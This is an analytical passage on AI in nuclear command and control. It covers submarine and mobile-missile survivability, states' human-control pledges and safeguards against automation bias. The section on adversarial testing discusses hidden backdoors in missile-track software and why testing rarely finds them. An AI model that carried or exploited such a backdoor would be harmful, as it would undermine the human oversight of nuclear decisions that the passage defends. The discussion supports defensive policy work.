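The size of the ocean helps to keep missile submarines hidden, even if AI improves the sensors used to find them. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of water, according to Stefanick (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away. Each sensor would cover about 314 square kilometres, so covering 30 million square kilometres would take about 95,000 sensors. If AI doubled the detection range, each sensor would cover four times the area, but the searcher would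 still need about 24,000 sensors.

Submarines are more exposed where they have to pass through narrow waters, as British and Chinese ones do. A line of 15 such sensors could cover a strait 300 kilometres wide, but it would detect a submarine only as it passed. Following the submarine afterwards would be much harder. Horowitz thinks underwater drones lack the power and communications to do this. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution likewise told Newsweek that basic physics limits communication with distant underwater drones (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*).

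Others are less sure that submarines will stay hidden. Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. *Transparent Oceans?*, a study looking ahead to the 2050s, warns that future sensors may make missile submarines impossible to hide.

In a thought experiment, Pruet and colleagues suppose that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, fitting a century of progress into a decade. A navy would still have to build and install the sensors, but the exercise shows how much a forecast like Sanchez's depends on the pace of research. The latest American missile submarines will be in service for decades, so their designers have to guess what sensors will exist well beyond the period today's forecasts cover.

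### Finding mobile missiles

Missile launchers on lorries survive by moving and hiding. Drones and satellites could watch for them, and AI could combine the images quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. Horowitz doubts this would be enough for a successful first strike. The attacker would have to find all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and strike before the launchers moved. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived.

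Even with very good tracking, an attacker could not be sure of destroying every launcher. If a state had 50 launchers and the attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 8 per cent. On average, two or three would survive to retaliate. This supports Horowitz's view that an attacker would hesitate.

On the same figures, the state under threat would expect to lose 47 or 48 of its 50 launchers, and might decide to disperse them early, fire on warning or automate its response. Tracking can therefore undermine a state's confidence in its second strike long before a disarming strike becomes attractive to its adversary.

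### What evidence would settle the disagreement?

| Point of disagreement | Would support Horowitz | Would support those who expect competition to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| How militaries behave under pressure | A state keeps AI out of a nuclear task because it cannot test it, even though a rival has gone ahead | A state shortens its tests or gives software more authority because it fears falling behind |
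| How leaders use the time saved | In exercises, leaders with faster warning make more checks and decide no earlier | Leaders decide earlier, or planners shorten the time allowed for a decision |
| Whether second-strike confidence survives better tracking | States keep relying on submarines and mobile missiles without changing their launch plans | States turn to launch on warning, predelegation or automation because they fear tracking |

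The behaviour of states with secure submarines would help much more in choosing between the two sides than the behaviour of North Korea. Both sides would expect North Korea to automate part of its nuclear command, because it is weak and under pressure. But if the United States gave untested AI a central role in nuclear warning while its leaders still believed that their submarines were safe, that would seriously weaken Horowitz's argument.

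How leaders would use the time AI saves is the easiest of these points to test. A military could run the same warning exercise with and without AI, and record when leaders decided and how many checks they made first. It could include both simulated attacks and false alarms to test whether the extra minutes led to better decisions.

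## Does keeping a human in control solve the problem?

Five nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, China and Pakistan) have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Their promises would rule out software that launches weapons on its own. But the promises differ on whether people must also control the information that leaders rely on, which is where automation bias, decision opacity and cyber vulnerability all arise.

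### What governments have promised

The United States has made one of the broadest promises to keep humans in control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the president" on nuclear use. The administration repeated this commitment in October 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). Britain and France have made an almost identical promise about their own "sovereign decisions".

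China's promise is narrower. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not cover the warnings and intelligence that come before the decision.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pakistan joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a 2024 summit document that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. It cites studies that found broad support for human control among Russian experts, and similar arguments from retired Indian officers, but neither amounts to a government commitment. Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made one either, and Israel does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons.

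American law adds little to the posture review. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". A president could revoke the posture review alone but would need Congress to repeal this statement. However, the statement carries no penalty. A stronger bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but the Congress of the time did not enact it.

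In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the United Nations' first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

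The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. All but the Central African Republic had also voted against it in committee a month earlier, when it passed by 115 to 8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) says that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained, as must India and Pakistan if RSIS counts them as nuclear-weapon states.

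Three of the opponents had promised human control, so voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean rejecting the principle. But the American position has hardened under the Trump administration. The United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US explanation that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

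The administration does not appear to have withdrawn the 2022 promise, but the military is using more AI in work that could inform a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it analyse and interpret large amounts of data. The commander did not name specific tasks in the quoted statement, so it does not prove that AI is used in nuclear warning or planning.

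At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Approving a decision without controlling its inputs

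"Human in the loop" usually means that a system cannot act until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts unless a person stops it. If software recommends a higher state of alert and the duty officer is still thinking a minute later, forces may already be moving under the second arrangement but not under the first. Su and colleagues find that states have no shared definition of these terms and have not specified which actions people must oversee.

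Even the stricter arrangement can fail if it covers only the final decision. For example, one program might discard missile tracks it classifies as false, a second might combine the rest, a language model might summarize the reports, and a planning tool might select three options for the president. The president would then read the summary and choose an option. A person would have made the decision, but the reported attack might not be real and the best option might not have been on the list.

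The American promise is broader because it also covers "informing" the president. According to the Arms Control Association, having a human in the loop has in practice meant that people verify and analyse information from nuclear command systems and deal with technical problems, as well as make the launch decision. But the promise does not define which actions are "critical" or how much a person has to do, so an officer who clicks "confirm" two seconds after every alert would still count as being in the loop.

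Adding more reviewers may not help much if they all rely on the same machine-written summary. Suppose three officials review each warning in turn, and each would let through 10 per cent of false ones. If they judge independently, only 1 false warning in 1,000 gets past all three. If the shared summary leads them to make the same mistakes, 1 in 10 gets through, the same as with one official.

In the Chinese ship incident, people handled the false report at every stage, but only a late check stopped the operation. A human decision just before an irreversible act can therefore be very valuable, and it also prevents a software fault from firing missiles by itself. But it works best when the person has time and another source of information. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what meaningful control would look like if AI sped up events so much that leaders had to rely on it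 to keep up.

### Helping officers to disagree with a machine

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the general principle of human control into working safeguards. States could adopt many of these safeguards without an agreement.

| Safeguard | Problem it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's | Automation bias | Time spent on every alert |
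| Showing sources and uncertainty | Opacity | More to read, and wider access to secrets |
| Training with deliberately wrong advice | Automation bias | Officers may start to reject correct warnings |
| One warning channel free of AI | Opacity and interference | Maintaining separate software and the skills to use it |
| Adversarial testing | Interference | Scarce experts and slower deployment |
| Fail-safe reviews | All three | Years of work by people with access to secrets |
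| Longer decision times | All three | Possible loss of land-based missiles |
| Hotlines | Opacity between rivals | Small |
| Agreements not to interfere with NC3 | Interference | Giving up intelligence and a possible advantage in war |

An officer could look at the infrared data and record a judgement before the software displayed its own. The officer would then have an independent opinion to defend. This would not eliminate automation bias. Participants in the aircraft-identification experiment also answered first, and some still changed their answers to follow wrong advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show how much answering first helped.

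The extra time seems manageable for missile tracks. If operators spent 30 seconds recording a judgement on each of 6,500 events a month, they would need about 54 hours a month. If software first removed 5,200 of the events, they would need about 11 hours, but nobody would look at the discarded tracks, which could include a real missile. Checking a random one in 20 of the discarded tracks would add about two hours. The method is less useful higher up the chain of command, because a president cannot form an independent judgement from raw radar data.

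Showing sources could prevent people from counting the same observation twice or mistaking a chatbot's output for an analyst's. The evidence for showing uncertainty is somewhat better, since it improved doctors' scores in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial. But an uncertainty estimate that is accurate in peacetime may be badly wrong in a crisis. Secrecy can also limit how much of a source is shown, because the reader of a summary may not be allowed to see the intercepted message behind it. The software could still show that a claim rests on one intercept and that a second report used the same one.

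People may also use such information selectively. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which groups of experts managed a simulated nuclear crisis. Participants tended to accept the AI's output when it supported their views and dismiss it when it didn't. The groups played the same scenario three times: first without disruptive technologies, then with AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and finally with added warnings about where bias might enter. The order was fixed, so any improvement in the last round could have come from practice rather than the warnings.

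Training people by deliberately giving them wrong advice looks promising, but the evidence is very limited. In Tao's simulated crisis, participants who had seen their aid fail once were much less likely to follow its wrong advice to launch. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, though nobody knows whether their training was the reason. Lectures may not be enough, since the Pakistani doctors did worse with wrong advice even though they had taken a course on AI.

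Planted errors would also let a military measure over-reliance. If an officer faced one a week and missed 20 per cent of them over a year, their true miss rate would probably lie between about 10 and 30 per cent, which is precise enough to identify someone who accepts almost everything. The exercises should include true warnings, or officers could get a perfect score by rejecting every alert. They also need to run on separate equipment, because the false alarm of 1979 began when a test scenario got into the live computers.

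### Changing the systems

A warning channel free of AI would preserve the independence that makes two sensors much more convincing than one. For example, radar data could go through its own fixed-rule software to a separate display, bypassing any shared model. Officers exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the data through a separate route, though those cases cannot show how well one would work against a modern cyberattack.

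Such a channel would be slower to use and might produce more false alarms. Officers would have to use it regularly to keep their skills, and the military would need to decide in advance what to do when the channel and the AI disagreed. If officers always sided with the AI, the separate channel would be useless. The channel also wouldn't protect leaders from a false intelligence summary.

The Arms Control Association proposes a related "firebreak", in which early-warning systems have no direct connection to the systems that authorise nuclear use, and a person has to translate the early-warning output for the authorisation systems. This should prevent a software fault or malware from passing directly between them, but it would take some extra time in each crisis. A false warning would still get through if the person copied out "attack confirmed" without checking it.

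In adversarial testing, specialists try to deceive or break into a system before an enemy does. This testing finds weaknesses that designers miss, as it did in most of the published defences against prompt injection.

A test that finds no backdoor is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a backdoor in missile-track software responds only to one combination of ten features, each with 20 possible values. There are about 10 trillion combinations, so testers who tried 1,000 a second would need about 325 years to get through them all. Testers can choose likelier combinations and inspect the training data, but they need staff and authority to do so, and the Pentagon has cut posts at its weapons-testing office.

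Fail-safe reviews examine nuclear weapons and the systems around them as a whole. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The United States completed one in 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. That review reportedly led the navy to fit a lock that missile submarine crews can open only with a code from outside the vessel. Congress ordered another review in 2021, before large language models came into wide use.

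A review of the whole system could find problems that tests of each part would miss. At Minab, for example, an analyst's note never reached commanders because the intelligence tool had no link to the target database. A review of nuclear systems might show that missile defence and nuclear warning use the same model, or that an alert threshold chosen for interceptors also determines what appears in a threat conference.

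Williams argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as the belief that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. A major update or a new use of a model should also lead to a smaller review between the regular ones, because a military that updated a model every month but held a review every five years would put about 60 versions into service between reviews. No published study has measured whether fail-safe reviews reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, so the case for them rests on past examples and on the kinds of fault they can find.

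### More time and better communication

More time can help with all three problems, because people can question a warning, trace its source and look for signs of an attack on the system. Governments can gain time by planning to respond only after nuclear explosions, or by keeping missile submarines farther from each other's coasts. In Barrett and colleagues' model, moving the submarines cut the median risk by two thirds. But extra time does not guarantee better judgement, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial were not rushed and still made mistakes.

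Sometimes a warning comes so late that a faster response could save almost no time. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said that in May 2025 his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. They suggest this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. The safer alternative is to make sure enough forces would survive for the government to wait until the missile had landed.

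Hotlines let one government ask another about a suspicious event, or explain that a movement was an accident. They cost little but only help if people use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two countries' militaries had a hotline, yet Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

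Nuclear rivals may reduce the risk by agreeing in advance when to contact each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. Rivals could extend such an agreement to cover unexpected actions by AI. They would also need a reliable way to authenticate messages, because AI can now imitate an official's voice.

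An agreement not to interfere with NC3 would address deliberate attacks and some of the fear they cause. The closest precedent is in several American and Russian arms treaties, in which each side promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. A promise about NC3 would be harder to keep because some warning satellites also help to shoot down conventional missiles, so they would be tempting targets in a conventional war. States could separate nuclear warning from conventional missions by using different satellites and networks, but that would be very expensive.

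### Objections to stricter rules

"AI" and "NC3" are both hard to define, which complicates any attempt to keep AI out of NC3 completely, as some people would prefer. If "AI" includes fixed-rule software, a ban would outlaw the processing that radars have used since the 1960s. If it means only machine learning, a state could still build a fixed-rule machine that launched nuclear weapons automatically. Su and colleagues write that in China "NC3" refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American definition also includes the infrastructure for situational awareness and planning. A treaty banning AI in NC3 might therefore cover American warning satellites but not Chinese ones.

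Governments could avoid part of this problem by banning an action instead of a technology. They could agree, for example, that no automatic system may issue a launch order without a person's approval. Such a rule would cover Perimeter as well as a neural network. But it would not cover a language model that summarises intelligence for a briefing, and nobody has proposed a clear boundary between information that counts as part of nuclear command and other information a leader receives.

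The second difficulty is verification, because inspectors could not be sure what software a command post was running. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only one. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, and methods for studying a network's internal activity do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

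Most of the safeguards do not need verification. A state that trains its officers to catch wrong advice, or keeps a separate radar channel, reduces its own risk of a mistaken launch even if its rival does nothing. Of the safeguards in the table, only hotlines and non-interference agreements require a partner. A state would still have reason to worry about a rival that took no precautions, but it should not neglect its own because of that.

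A third objection is that slower procedures could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to destroy a state's missiles or kill its leaders before the state could respond. This objection is much weaker for a country with hidden submarines than for one that keeps all its warheads on land. Even a country with submarines would need a way to order retaliation if its leaders were dead, such as Britain's letters of last resort. Most of the other safeguards would add seconds at most to the response, so the objection applies mainly to longer decision times.

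Finally, some governments may prefer ambiguity. A state that wants rivals to fear an automatic response would lose that advantage if it credibly promised human control. Other states would lose less, because they can reveal that a person must approve a launch without revealing when that person would do so. The United States already promises human control while keeping its rivals uncertain about whether it would launch on warning.

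A binding agreement looks unlikely for now. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the outcome of UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the nuclear resolution as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. RSIS is more positive and thinks the resolution has created an important platform for discussing what people should control. Those discussions could start with the difference between the American and Chinese promises. If China extended its promise to cover the actions that inform the decision as well as the decision itself, the two countries would at least have to discuss which actions those are.
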